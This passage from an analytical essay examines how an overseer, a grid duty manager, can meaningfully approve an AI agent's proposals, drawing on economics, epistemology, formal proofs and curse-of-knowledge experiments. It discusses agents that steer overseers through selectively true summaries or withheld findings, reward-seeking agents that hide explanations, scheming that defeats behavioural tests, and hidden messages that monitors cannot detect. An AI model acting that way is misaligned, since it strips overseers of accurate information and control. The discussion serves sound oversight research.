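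This motive disappears when the agent shares the manager's aims. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for a sender whose payoff is convex in the receiver's beliefs, which roughly means that the sender gains when those beliefs move towards certainty. A sender who shares the receiver's aims always meets this condition, because a rational receiver who knows more can't do worse by those aims. When their aims only partly match, closer agreement can make the sender's best message more informative, but it can also make it less informative, because a receiver who already leans towards what the sender wants needs less persuading.

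The threshold remains regardless of the sender's aims. The manager's answer jumps from no to yes at one point, so a small difference in what they hear can reverse it, and whoever designs the message decides which findings fall on which side. The model also assumes that the sender designs the investigation before knowing the result and can't hide the result afterwards. An agent that writes free text after finishing its analysis has neither restriction.

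Training can also make the aims diverge. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers an agent rewarded for the overseer's evaluation of its action and for how informative its explanation is. When a good explanation would lower the evaluation, the agent tends either to withhold it or to choose actions that are easy to explain instead of good ones. Saunders proposes that the overseer evaluate each action before reading its explanation, but using all earlier explanations, and reward the agent only for information that is new to the overseer. The agent can then earn reward only once for a bad action that looks good and the explanation that exposes it, because the overseer will recognise the action the second time.

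Saunders lists several drawbacks to the proposal. Each kind of explanation earns its reward only once, which makes training harder. The proposal also doesn't help if the overseer learns nothing about similar actions from the explanation. Finally, an agent may be able to carry out a bad strategy long before it can explain it. That delay may be long for the duty manager, who can't yet follow the explanations.

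### Who actually decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone studies them, and for each of the two at least one project is very bad. If the boss has learned the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because overruling it would mean picking blindly.

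Suppose the boss learns the payoffs in 10% of cases and the subordinate, independently, in 80%. The boss then makes 10% of the decisions and the subordinate effectively makes 72%, even though the boss has the right to overrule the subordinate in every case. In the remaining 18%, neither knows enough to start a project. Aghion and Tirole find that the subordinate gains real authority when the boss has too many activities to supervise or too little time before a decision. The duty manager on a hot evening may have both problems.

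How much the boss loses by rubber-stamping the subordinate's favourite project depends on how well it suits her. If the two always favour the same project, she loses nothing. Control passes to the better informed party even when their aims are identical, but in the model this does harm only when their aims differ. An honest agent that shares the manager's goals has real authority over most of the decisions it submits, and someone who looked only at the outcomes might never notice.

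Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, also model the effort of explaining and listening. The sender puts in effort *x*, the receiver puts in effort *y*, and the receiver understands with probability *xy*. Their example is a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader with one minute can judge only whether the author is likely to be right, while one with the time, interest and training can judge the proof itself. An AI agent may easily write a clear explanation, but that doesn't help much if the manager has little attention to give. If *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.1, the manager understands the explanation one time in ten.

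In their basic model, the sender always wants approval and doesn't know whether the action is good for the receiver. Suppose a good action is worth +2 to the receiver and a bad one −2. If 40% of proposals are good, the receiver refuses by default, so the sender has to explain. If the receiver understands the explanation half the time, they gain 0.4 on average, before subtracting the effort of listening. If 51% are good, the receiver approves by default, and an explanation could only lead them to refuse. The sender therefore stops explaining, and the receiver's average gain falls to 0.04, so the receiver does worse with the more trustworthy sender. Evidence of the sender's credibility can also leave the receiver worse off, because moderately good evidence encourages both sides to work at the explanation, while very good evidence leads them to stop.

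This depends on the sender wanting approval even for bad actions. An agent that shares the manager's aims would welcome a well-founded refusal, so it has a reason to keep explaining whenever the manager might know something it doesn't. The effort problem partly remains because, as Dewatripont and Tirole point out, each side bears the burden of its own effort even when both want the same decision.

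They also distinguish supervisory decisions, which the receiver only has to approve or refuse, from executive ones, which the receiver can't carry out without understanding. A recommendation without reasons can work only for supervisory decisions. The manager's approval seems to be supervisory, but if the manager must then justify the power cut to the hospital or to a board of directors, they need the reasons too.

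A manager can sometimes force an explanation by refusing any proposal they don't understand. Dewatripont and Tirole find that this can work even where the receiver would otherwise approve by default, provided the sender knows which actions are good for the receiver (Proposition 2). The sender then has to explain the good actions to get them approved. Similarly, Kamenica and Gentzkow note in a footnote that a receiver could force full disclosure if they could commit to the sender's least favourite action whenever any doubt remained. Such a policy is useful against a sender who is holding back. But an honest agent that has already explained as well as it can has nothing more to disclose, so the manager would only lose every good proposal they failed to follow.

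### When better information makes an overseer do worse

Even an agent that shares the overseer's aims can have a reason to tell the overseer less. Garber and colleagues show this for an overseer who infers nothing from the agent's decision to ask (Proposition 6.3). Their example has six equally likely states in a grid. The overseer sees something about the row, and the agent sees the column.

| | Column A | Column B |
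|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

An overseer who can see the exact row approves in row 1 and refuses in rows 2 and 3, since row 2 averages −0.5. The agent does best by always asking, and the action goes through only in the two cells of row 1. The expected payoff is 2/6, or 1/3.

Now suppose the overseer can tell only whether they are in row 3. Rows 1 and 2 together average +0.25, so the overseer approves in both. Because the agent can rely on that approval, it asks in column A and switches itself off in column B, which avoids the loss of 3. The action goes through in the top two cells of column A, for a payoff of 3/6, or 1/2.

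The better informed overseer refuses in row 2 because of a danger that the agent would have screened out. If they understood that the agent asks only in column A, they would approve in row 2 and get 1/2 as well. Garber and colleagues prove that more information never lowers the payoff when both sides play optimally, so the loss comes entirely from the overseer ignoring the agent's behaviour.

A grid manager who learns that cuts of this kind sometimes trip a second line may refuse a cut that the agent has already checked for that fault. An agent that predicted this refusal would have a reason to leave the fault out of its message. It could instead mention both the fault and the check, but that helps only if the manager understands and believes the check.

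### Is steering manipulation?

The agent can't avoid steering the overseer, because it can't send everything and saying nothing also leads to a particular answer. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. The manager in the four-finding example reasons throughout, so by this definition the agent that tells them about a net gain probably isn't manipulating them. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in conversations, counts concealing facts and creating information asymmetry as manipulation. Taken literally, that would cover every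 short message from an agent that knows more than its reader, which is too broad to be useful here. However, "concealing" may imply an intention to hide.

Covertness is a more difficult criterion. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions, and its most dangerous forms work without the target fully realising how their judgement is being shaped. An honest agent may have no intention to hide, but the manager who approves after hearing about a net gain usually doesn't know that another true sentence would have made them refuse.

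Suppose two agents reach the −1 finding and tell the manager that disaster is ruled out. One is filling in a form that always asks this question, while the other chose the sentence because it would get a yes. If the definition of manipulation requires intent, only the second agent manipulates. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) recommends an indifference criterion, under which, roughly, influence is manipulative when its source doesn't care whether it reveals good reasons to the target. The second agent seems to manipulate by that criterion too. Yet the manager hears the same words and loses the same amount either way. The intention matters for judging the agent and for deciding what to train out of it, but an agent with blameless intentions can leave the manager with just as little control.

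So far the payoff table has settled which answers are right, but people often don't have one. In alignment research, a corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it, and many accounts add that it should keep them informed without manipulating them. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* objects that human goals are under-determined and open to influence, so it is very hard to draw a principled line between manipulating people and giving them information or counsel. The duty manager may never have decided how much risk to a hospital is acceptable to protect a region. An agent that begins with the hospital might then leave the manager with different values than one that begins with the region, and neither answer could be called a mistake, because the manager had no earlier preference to judge it against.

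In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong argues that outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what humans value, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. Paul Christiano, whose account of corrigibility Armstrong was discussing, agreed in a comment that if there is a useful concept here, nobody has defined it precisely yet.

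An exact definition may not be necessary. If people have a rough sense of being informed and in control, they can object when an agent starts to erode it, and a corrigible agent will listen. This seems a reasonable hope for most uses of an assistant, but a weaker one when an agent steers people with true summaries, because someone who hears and understands one accurate sentence has no reason to feel uninformed. For a twenty-minute power cut, where the manager's goals are fairly settled, we think it is more useful to ask whether their answer depends on the facts. Under-determined goals become a serious difficulty for larger decisions, such as whether to rebuild the grid around a different source of power.

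### Four remedies

The manager could choose the question. This works perfectly in the four-finding example if they ask about net gain, but a question chosen at random from the seven yields about 1.04 on average, roughly half of what is available. The duty manager might well ask whether the voltage is normal. The true answer according to the company manual is yes, which would lead them to refuse. Choosing a good question requires some of the concepts the manager lacks.

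Follow-up questions help more, since two well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify any of the four findings. A "guilty" result leaves Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge exactly undecided, and they observe that the judge would gain from even a little extra information. For questions the manager doesn't think of, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests training an AI to volunteer whatever it expects the user would want to know. An agent trained this way would probably mention the stability margin, but it would again be choosing part of what the manager is told.

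Another remedy is to fix the format in advance, so that the agent can't pick its facts after seeing the finding. The manager can then learn what each answer usually means, and outsiders can examine the form before anyone relies on it. But the prosecutor also fixes his investigation in advance, and still gets twice as many convictions as the facts warrant. Much depends on who writes the form. A safety department might reasonably require every query to state whether disaster is ruled out. If the manager hears only that, they will approve every −1, even though the agent didn't choose what to report. A fixed form also has no field for dangers that nobody foresaw, which are a large part of the reason for having the agent ask.

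With rival summaries, the manager would get the strongest true case for each answer, perhaps from two agents. Using the three questions in the table, this works for every finding. If the finding is +2, one side reports a net gain and the other reports that this is not the best case, so only +2 fits both. If it is −1, one side reports that disaster is ruled out and the other that there is no net gain, so only −1 fits. At +6 and −9, only one side has a true case to make. But the manager has to combine the two statements, and it is easier to pick the more alarming one. If both summaries depend on the idea of a reactive margin, the manager has twice as much to read and still can't weigh one against the other. Experiments with opposed advisers test how well people use such summaries.

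Finally, the agent could warn the manager when another true summary would reverse their answer. If it considers only the three questions in the table, it gives the warning at +2 and −1. On the evening when the hospital has no backup power, "net gain" with a warning means +2, which the manager knows is really −1, so they refuse. Without a warning, it means +6, and they approve. The payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the same as with full information. The warning doesn't make up for a poor question, though. On an ordinary evening, "disaster is ruled out" with a warning leaves +2 and −1 as possibilities, which average +0.5, so the manager still approves the bad cut.

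The warning also loses much of its value if the agent searches too widely. With all seven questions, some true answer would reverse the manager's decision at +6, +2 and −1, so the warning appears every time except at −9. The manager then learns from it only that disaster is ruled out. To be useful, the warning has to cover only summaries a sensible adviser might have sent, and someone has to decide which those are. The agent must also predict how the manager would respond to messages they never receive, which is hard if it tends to overestimate what the manager understands.

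## Arguments over whether approval needs understanding, trust or checks

A warning or a follow-up question helps only if the overseer can understand the reply, and some proposals rest on arguments the overseer can't follow. Paul Christiano gives an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

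Approving a decision and watching the result is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. An accelerator takes years to build, so mistakes may take years to show up. A twenty-minute power cut is soon over, but if the duty manager approves it and the rest of the region keeps its power, it is hard to tell whether the cut prevented a collapse or none was coming. The manager would learn more by refusing, because the grid would then either fail or hold, but refusing risks the collapse that the cut was meant to prevent.

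Competition makes refusing harder. Christiano says in the same interview that developers can't take things slowly because others aren't, and a company that refused every design it couldn't follow would fall behind one that approved them. A regional grid usually has no rival operator, so the duty manager can refuse more freely, though refusing risks a blackout.

Understanding, trust and checking each offer a way to make the choice between signing off and refusing less stark.

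### Teaching the overseer first

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes that an AI should ask a person before any consequential action. His examples are a transaction above a certain value and a decision that significantly affects someone, such as firing them. To approve the action, the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its costs and benefits, not just press "OK". The AI might need to teach them the background first, and perhaps give them a quiz. The AI itself would enforce the rule. Schulman calls the idea preliminary and "deeply flawed in its own ways".

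Schulman doesn't ask the person to retrace the calculation. The duty manager could learn why reactive power has to come from nearby and why a normal voltage reading can mislead, and still take the agent's simulations on trust. The particle accelerator is a harder case because the physics argument is itself the reason for the design, and it may not be possible to shorten it.

Meeting the requirement also takes time. At two minutes a step, the lesson on voltage collapse lasts fourteen minutes. If the manager receives 20 queries in an eight-hour shift and each needs a different lesson of this length, the lessons take 280 minutes, well over half the shift. If all 20 are about voltage, the manager needs the lesson only once, and with a minute for each query the total is 34 minutes. Teaching is therefore practical for an agent that keeps returning to the same few subjects, especially if it can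 give the lesson on a quiet morning, and least practical for a danger that nobody has seen before.

Schulman expects a lot of pressure to drop the rule because it slows things down. He thinks regulation is a more serious problem, because regulators who can restrict what AIs do on their own will face pressure to protect every kind of job. He compares this to New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. A separate problem with the quiz is that the agent may write both the lesson and the questions. Someone would also have to show that people who pass make better decisions.

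### What happens to experts who must explain themselves

Requiring an overseer to understand a decision might be a mistake even if understanding took no time. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that making experts justify their actions to non-experts can undermine their expertise. Outsiders cannot follow many of an expert's actual reasons, so experts who need their approval look for reasons they will accept. This changes what the experts do as well as what they say.

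The argument depends on how many expert reasons non-experts cannot grasp. Some are explicit but take training to assess, such as a climate scientist's evaluation of a computer model. Others are hard to put into words. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance from skin tone, movement and eye contact that a baby needs immediate attention. An agent whose judgement comes from a trained neural network may often have reasons that are similarly hard to put into words.

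Nguyen describes three effects of the pressure, which he calls deception, limitation and guidance. His examples include the National Endowment for the Arts, the American arts funding body, which Congress criticised early on for supporting plays with poor box-office returns. Members of Congress couldn't easily judge whether a play was groundbreaking, but anyone could look up its ticket sales. An expert who deceives makes the same decisions as before and invents a public justification. With limitation, the funders would rule out plays that wouldn't sell enough tickets, then choose the best of the rest on artistic grounds. With guidance, they would start picking plays for their ticket sales.

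Nguyen considers deception the least intrusive effect, because it leaves the experts' decisions unchanged. An honest agent can't deceive, so the pressure to justify itself can only affect what it proposes. Suppose the duty manager readily accepts one reason for a power cut, a low voltage reading. An agent that needs the manager's agreement could learn to hold back its proposals until the reading falls. Its explanations would all be true and easy to follow, but the cuts would come late, because the reading alone is a poor guide to how close the grid is to collapse. The manager would see well-explained requests and never hear of the earlier cuts that the agent didn't propose. Saunders has a similar worry about agents that earn rewards for informative explanations.

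Nguyen is mainly concerned with explanations to the public, often in the form of a single number, and he says that other kinds of transparency do less harm. The public can't take a course in theatre criticism before judging a grant, but a single duty manager can learn about reactive power and so accept a wider range of reasons. Schulman's agent would be trying to widen that range. *Glass Hospitals*, a 2025 article on medical expertise, makes the related suggestion that experts should adapt their interpretation to different patients and audiences, and that a general norm of transparency is the wrong basis for their authority.

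This answers Nguyen only where the overseer has time to learn. He notes that a scientist who becomes a chief executive may have the background to assess the company's research but not the time. The agent could instead explain itself to a grid engineer, who already knows the concepts. Nguyen describes a similar arrangement, in which one philosophy department sends its students' writing to another for assessment. This reassures people who trust philosophers in general, but not a state legislator who suspects that all philosophy is worthless. A manager who accepts the engineer's verdict likewise relies on trust in engineers.

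Nguyen accepts that intrusive oversight can be right when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. An honest agent can still be mistaken or lack information that the manager has. To use that information, the manager mostly needs to understand the consequences of the power cut, and much less of the physics. A manager who knows that the hospital's generator is away for repair can object as soon as they hear which district will lose power. Schulman's demand that the person understand the costs and benefits therefore seems easier to defend than a demand that they understand the whole argument.

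### Good reasons to trust an adviser

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is often rational to believe experts whose reasoning one can't follow, and that an expert's superior knowledge gives the expert rational authority over the layperson. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig accepts that deferring to experts undermines the layperson's intellectual autonomy. If he is right, a manager who rejects the agent's judgement about voltage stability because they can't follow it is less rational than one who accepts it.

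Hardwig also describes such reliance as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reason to think they are good. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party assessments of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. He is asking how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. The duty manager usually has only one agent to judge, which makes some of the evidence harder to get.

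The experts' arguments give a novice limited direct help. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if the novice can find out whether it is true, and esoteric if not. In the grid agent's message, the failure of a transmission line is exoteric, while the 40-megavar margin and the step from that margin to the need for a cut are esoteric. Because that step is esoteric, the manager could confirm every fact and still not know whether the conclusion follows.

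A novice can, however, watch how experts debate. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every point the other makes, and the other offers none, Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them. They may be nearly worthless from an AI adviser, which can answer just as fluently when it is wrong. Experiments would have to show how well laypeople use such signs.

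Third parties can vouch for an adviser with a rating or credential. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a report from outside evaluators. An employer can infer more from an engineer's licence than how the engineer did on the exam, because people who pass have usually had similar training and experience. It is less clear what an AI's test results imply beyond the test. Software updates add to the doubt, because a new version of an agent may differ from the old one in ways the manager can't see. By contrast, Goldman thinks it plausible that proven experts pass on comparable expertise to the people they train.

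An adviser's interests matter even when the adviser is sincere. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI agent's developer also has interests, and the agent's training may have rewarded some answers more than others. If a developer earns a bonus for every blackout avoided and faces no penalty for needless cuts, it may train an agent that sincerely overestimates the danger. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect, because the other experts the novice might consult share it.

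### When agreement counts

A manager who asks a second AI whether it agrees with the first may learn nothing from the answer. Goldman shows why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their opinions add nothing once you know the guru's.

He uses Bayes' rule to explain why. Let *H* be the claim that a collapse threatens. One adviser's warning multiplies the odds of *H* by

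P(first warns | *H*) / P(first warns | not *H*).

A second adviser's agreement multiplies them again by

P(second warns | first warns and *H*) / P(second warns | first warns and not *H*).

If the second adviser is as likely to repeat a false warning as a true one, the second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This holds even if the second adviser repeats only 80% of the first adviser's warnings, as long as true and false ones are repeated at the same rate.

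In our own example, the grid is at risk of collapse on 10% of hot evenings. The grid agent warns the manager on 90% of the evenings when there is a risk and on 20% of the other hot evenings, so a warning raises the probability of a risk from 10% to 33%. The table shows what happens if a second adviser also warns the manager.

| Second adviser | Repeats a true warning | Repeats a false warning | Probability of danger after both warnings |
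|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with unrelated errors | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Similar model, with partly shared errors | 95% | 60% | 44% |
| Identical copy | 100% | 100% | 33% |

The similar model is as accurate overall as the unrelated adviser, but the manager learns much less from its agreement. If it doesn't repeat the warning, though, the probability of danger falls from 33% to about 6%, the same as with the unrelated adviser.

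Goldman argues that a novice can't assume experts are independent, because people in the same field often take their views from a common source. Models trained on much the same text, or agents reading the same faulty sensor, could also share errors. Goldman says a second adviser can be at least partly independent if it reaches its view from separate evidence, or if it examines the first adviser's reasons critically enough that it might have rejected them. On the grid, a conventional stability program that takes its own measurements would probably give a better second opinion than another copy of the agent, even if the program were somewhat less accurate.

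### Whether a good record transfers

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can judge some of an expert's past answers, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell when it starts working again. An expert who repeatedly picks the right answer from a great many, as a doctor does when choosing among thousands of medicines, is unlikely to be just lucky.

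Requests to approve power cuts are a poor test of the agent's judgement. The agent has only two answers to choose from, and if the grid stays up after a cut, the manager cannot tell whether the cut prevented a collapse or was unnecessary. Numerical forecasts, such as the voltage at a named substation in an hour, could be more informative because the manager can check them later against the meter. However, accurate forecasts on ordinary days are only indirect evidence of good judgement in a rare emergency.

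Even a perfect record can't rule out rare mistakes. An agent that gets 1% of its proposals wrong has about a 5% chance of getting 300 right in a row. An average also hides differences between kinds of decision. Suppose the agent is right about 99% of routine cuts and 70% of unusual ones, and one proposal in a hundred is unusual. Its overall record is 98.7%. If the company gives the agent harder work because of this record, so that half of its proposals are unusual, its accuracy falls to 84.5% although its abilities haven't changed.

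Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, model the same problem as a person deciding whether to delegate to an AI. They use a theorem by Dorst and colleagues that, when the person and the AI have the same values, the person should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if they totally trust the AI. Total trust means that whenever the person learns that the AI expects a quantity to be at least *t*, the person expects it to be at least *t* too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that when values may differ, delegating everything also requires near-perfect alignment.

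Delegating one kind of decision takes much less. In one example from Herrmann and colleagues, the AI is underconfident about the weather. It gives a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and a 40% chance when there will be none. The person can do well by letting it choose whether to accept a bet on rain, even though they would sometimes disagree with its choice if they knew its forecast. Herrmann and colleagues also show that a more capable AI can face different decisions from those the person would have faced, so its past performance is a weaker guide. A manager could therefore give a good record on small cuts full weight when considering the next small cut, but very little when considering a plan to split the grid into islands.

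### Trust based on tests

Overseers may have no useful record of some decisions and no realistic prospect of understanding them. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the view that avoiding deference becomes uncompetitive, and eventually infeasible, as AIs improve. Full deference goes far beyond approving a proposal, because AIs would do virtually all the work of building better aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood Research concentrates on a rushed handover, which it considers hugely risky, and would much prefer more time.

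Since people couldn't check most of this work, Redwood Research proposes relying on behavioural tests. Developers would first have to rule out problems that make such tests misleading, above all scheming, where an AI behaves well in tests to hide different aims. They would then test the AI's capabilities and alignment, and improve it without merely fitting it to the tests. The essay mostly assumes that other methods have dealt with scheming, so its subject is roughly an honest agent.

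Even if an AI is honest, a large problem remains, because tests have to predict its behaviour on tasks that nobody could have checked. Some of those tasks would also run at a scale that the tests can't match, or would be too risky to try out. Redwood Research expects tests to give developers a decent amount of information for improving the AI, but does not claim that they will give a high level of assurance. It hopes the AIs themselves will help somewhat, since a sufficiently aligned and wise AI would work to make its successors safer to rely on. It also allows for partial deference, in which people hand over some kinds of task and keep others.

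Testing is easier on the grid. Engineers can simulate thousands of hot evenings, including some that end in collapse, and see when the agent asks for a cut. They could also give it the data from Ohio up to 15:45 on 14 August 2003, though an agent that had read the published inquiry would already know what happened next. Simulated failures avoid that problem, but they test the agent only on dangers the simulation's designers understood.

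A critic could object that trust makes the approval step pointless. A manager who approves everything from an agent with good test results has really only decided to use that agent, and gives the same answer whether or not tonight's cut is a mistake. This is a fair objection to asking the manager about each cut, but it doesn't show that trust is irrational. The company could ask the manager less often and put the saved effort into testing the agent, while still letting the manager object when they know something the agent doesn't.

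### Proofs that a computer can check

An overseer can sometimes approve an argument without following it or trusting whoever produced it, most clearly in mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and remarked that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A formal proof can remove much of that difficulty. Its author writes each step in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how anyone found the proof.

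OpenAI used this method in August 2026 for its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People used the model that had found the arguments to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each argument, according to the announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Quartz (2026) reported that the manuscript ran to 249 pages and that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step without a proof.

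Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve in the August work. That number doesn't affect whether a checked proof is valid, but anyone judging the model by its track record would need it, because ten successes in ten attempts would be very different from ten in a thousand.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but a person must still judge whether that statement matches the theorem people care about. For example, it is an unproven conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A correct formal version is that for every number *n* there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If someone leaves out "larger than *n*", the pair 3 and 5 is enough to prove the statement, and Lean will accept the proof.

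Definitions can cause the same trouble even when the statement itself contains no mistake. Lean's main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 for convenience, so one can prove in Lean that some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0. Someone also has to check that the file doesn't add its own assumptions, because Lean lets an author declare a new axiom without using "sorry".

When a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, readers don't need to trust the reasoning, but someone still has to understand the statement that was proved. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so checking only the statement saves a great deal of work. However, the reader has to know what each definition in it means. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, a non-mathematician who sees only that Lean accepted the file can't tell whether the AI has proved a famous theorem or something easier.

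### When checking takes the agent's knowledge

Outside mathematics, an overseer often can't recognise a good answer without knowing what the agent knows. Christiano calls the task of evaluating an agent in such cases "informed oversight". *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) explains the problem using the example of an overseer who rewards an agent for good answers, and shows that it can arise even if the overseer is more intelligent than the agent.

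In one example, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions and hands in only some of the numbers. The overseer wants to know whether those numbers belong to a full solution. They can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions they find won't match the agent's numbers. In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. Since they can't detect such messages, they have to score every picture the same, so the agent has no incentive to leave the messages out.

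The overseer can check the Sudoku agent's claim if the agent hands over the rest of the solution, but the agent with the cat picture has nothing similar to hand over, because it claims that something is absent. jessicat draws the same contrast with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. If an agent claims to have produced a code from a certain kind of input, it can reveal the input so that the overseer can recompute the code. It can't so easily prove a claim that no such input exists.

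Many safety claims are claims that something is absent, such as "this plan has no dangerous side effect". Mathematicians can sometimes prove that something doesn't exist, but a proof about a power grid would apply only to a model of the grid.

As one remedy, jessicat considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes, though the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind works. Christiano's approach to training, iterative amplification, gives the human overseer several copies of the current AI as assistants, in the hope that together they remain smarter than the AI in training. He says the human's part would be fairly minimal by the end of training a superintelligent AI this way. If the duty manager used copies of the grid agent to examine a request, the copies might find errors the manager would miss. But they might also share the agent's blind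 spots, and the manager would have to trust them.

### What the duty manager could check

The grid agent's request combines several claims, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | Possible check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A transmission line failed half an hour ago | Ring the neighbouring control room | Very little |
| The only large generator nearby can give no more voltage support | Ring the power station | Whether some other source could help |
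| The margin at the main substation is 40 megavars | Ask an engineer to run a separate stability program | Errors in the measurements or grid model that both calculations use |
| The cut will restore a safe margin | Run the program with the district disconnected | The same errors |
| No smaller cut would be enough | Try smaller cuts in the program | Remedies that nobody thought to try |
| The hospital can manage for twenty minutes | Ring the hospital | Whether its backup power will work |
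| The danger justifies the harm to the district | None, because this is a judgement of value | How much risk is acceptable |

The stability program is the manager's closest equivalent to Lean, and it has a similar weakness. It can confirm that the voltage recovers in the model, but someone has to check that the model matches the real grid, which took investigators thousands of hours after the 2003 blackout. Checks also help only if people believe the results, and FirstEnergy's operators at first didn't believe the telephone reports of failed lines.

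A rule that every claim must be checkable could distort the agent's proposals in the way Nguyen describes. He takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how the US State Department rates other countries' efforts against sex trafficking. The ratings rely on arrests and convictions, which are easy to verify. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty has fewer traffickers to convict, so it appears to be failing. A grid agent under a similar rule might choose a remedy that a phone call can justify over a better one that depends on simulations.

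The manager can avoid some of this by checking a sample of the agent's claims to estimate its accuracy, rather than refusing every proposal that contains a claim they can't check. In an emergency, they should first check whatever is most likely to change their decision. Suppose the agent is right about a generator's limits 98% of the time, but the hospital lacks backup power on one evening in ten. If either problem would make the manager refuse the cut, and they have time for only one call, calling the hospital is five times as likely to change their decision as calling the power station.

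## Experiments on experts explaining to novices

An agent has to predict what the duty manager already knows and where they will get lost before it can teach them anything. People who know more than their listener often overestimate how much the listener knows or will grasp, a tendency called the curse of knowledge.

### Guessing what a less informed person would think

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber introduced the term "curse of knowledge", which they credit to Robin Hogarth. They wanted to know whether money, feedback or a market would remove the bias.

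In the first stage, 51 students at the Wharton business school read short reports on eight real companies and predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students then read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in. They guessed the first group's average prediction and earned money for guesses within 10% of it. They should have ignored the actual earnings, because the first group hadn't seen them.

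Let *U* be the first group's average prediction, *A* the actual earnings and *G* an informed student's guess. The size of the bias is

*w* = (*G* − *U*) / (*A* − *U*).

A student who ignores the extra information has a *w* of 0, and one who assumes everybody shares it has a *w* of 1. If the first group predicted $3.00 and the company earned $4.00, a guess of $3.40 gives a *w* of 0.4.

At the University of Chicago, 32 business students made these guesses individually, and their guesses leaned on average towards the actual earnings. Thirteen of them were told the right answer after each guess, but they were no less biased than the 19 who weren't. With so few people and only eight companies, slow learning could have gone unnoticed. Another 31 students made the same guesses without seeing the actual earnings and didn't show this bias, so the error came from the extra information.

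Camerer and colleagues also had Wharton students, in two markets of nine, trade assets that paid out the first group's average prediction. Anyone who overestimated that prediction risked paying too much. These traders were about half as biased as the students who guessed alone. The reduction was statistically significant for three of the eight companies, but for two others the traders were slightly more biased. The less biased traders made somewhat more than their share of the bids and trades, which probably gave the others a hint about the assets' value.

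In the power grid example, an honest agent could write too short a message under this formula. Suppose the agent puts the probability of a collapse at 90%, and a manager who has seen only the voltage reading would put it at 10%. If *w* is 0.5, the agent expects the manager to start at 50%, so it writes for someone who is already half convinced. No market corrects this error, because a single agent writes the message and nobody bets on how the manager will interpret it.

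The students in this experiment had learned only one extra number, which didn't make them experts, but they still couldn't set it aside. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, which covers four experiments with trivia questions, likewise reports that people's own knowledge consistently contaminates their estimates of what others know. Explicitly warning people to avoid the bias doesn't reduce it.

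The best-known demonstration is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 dissertation at Stanford University. Participants tapped the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and predicted how often listeners would recognise them. They expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners recognised only 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5%. The listener hears only knocking, without the tune that the tapper hears in their head. The dissertation is unpublished and its figures circulate mainly through other people's summaries, so it is more useful for illustrating the bias than for estimating its size.

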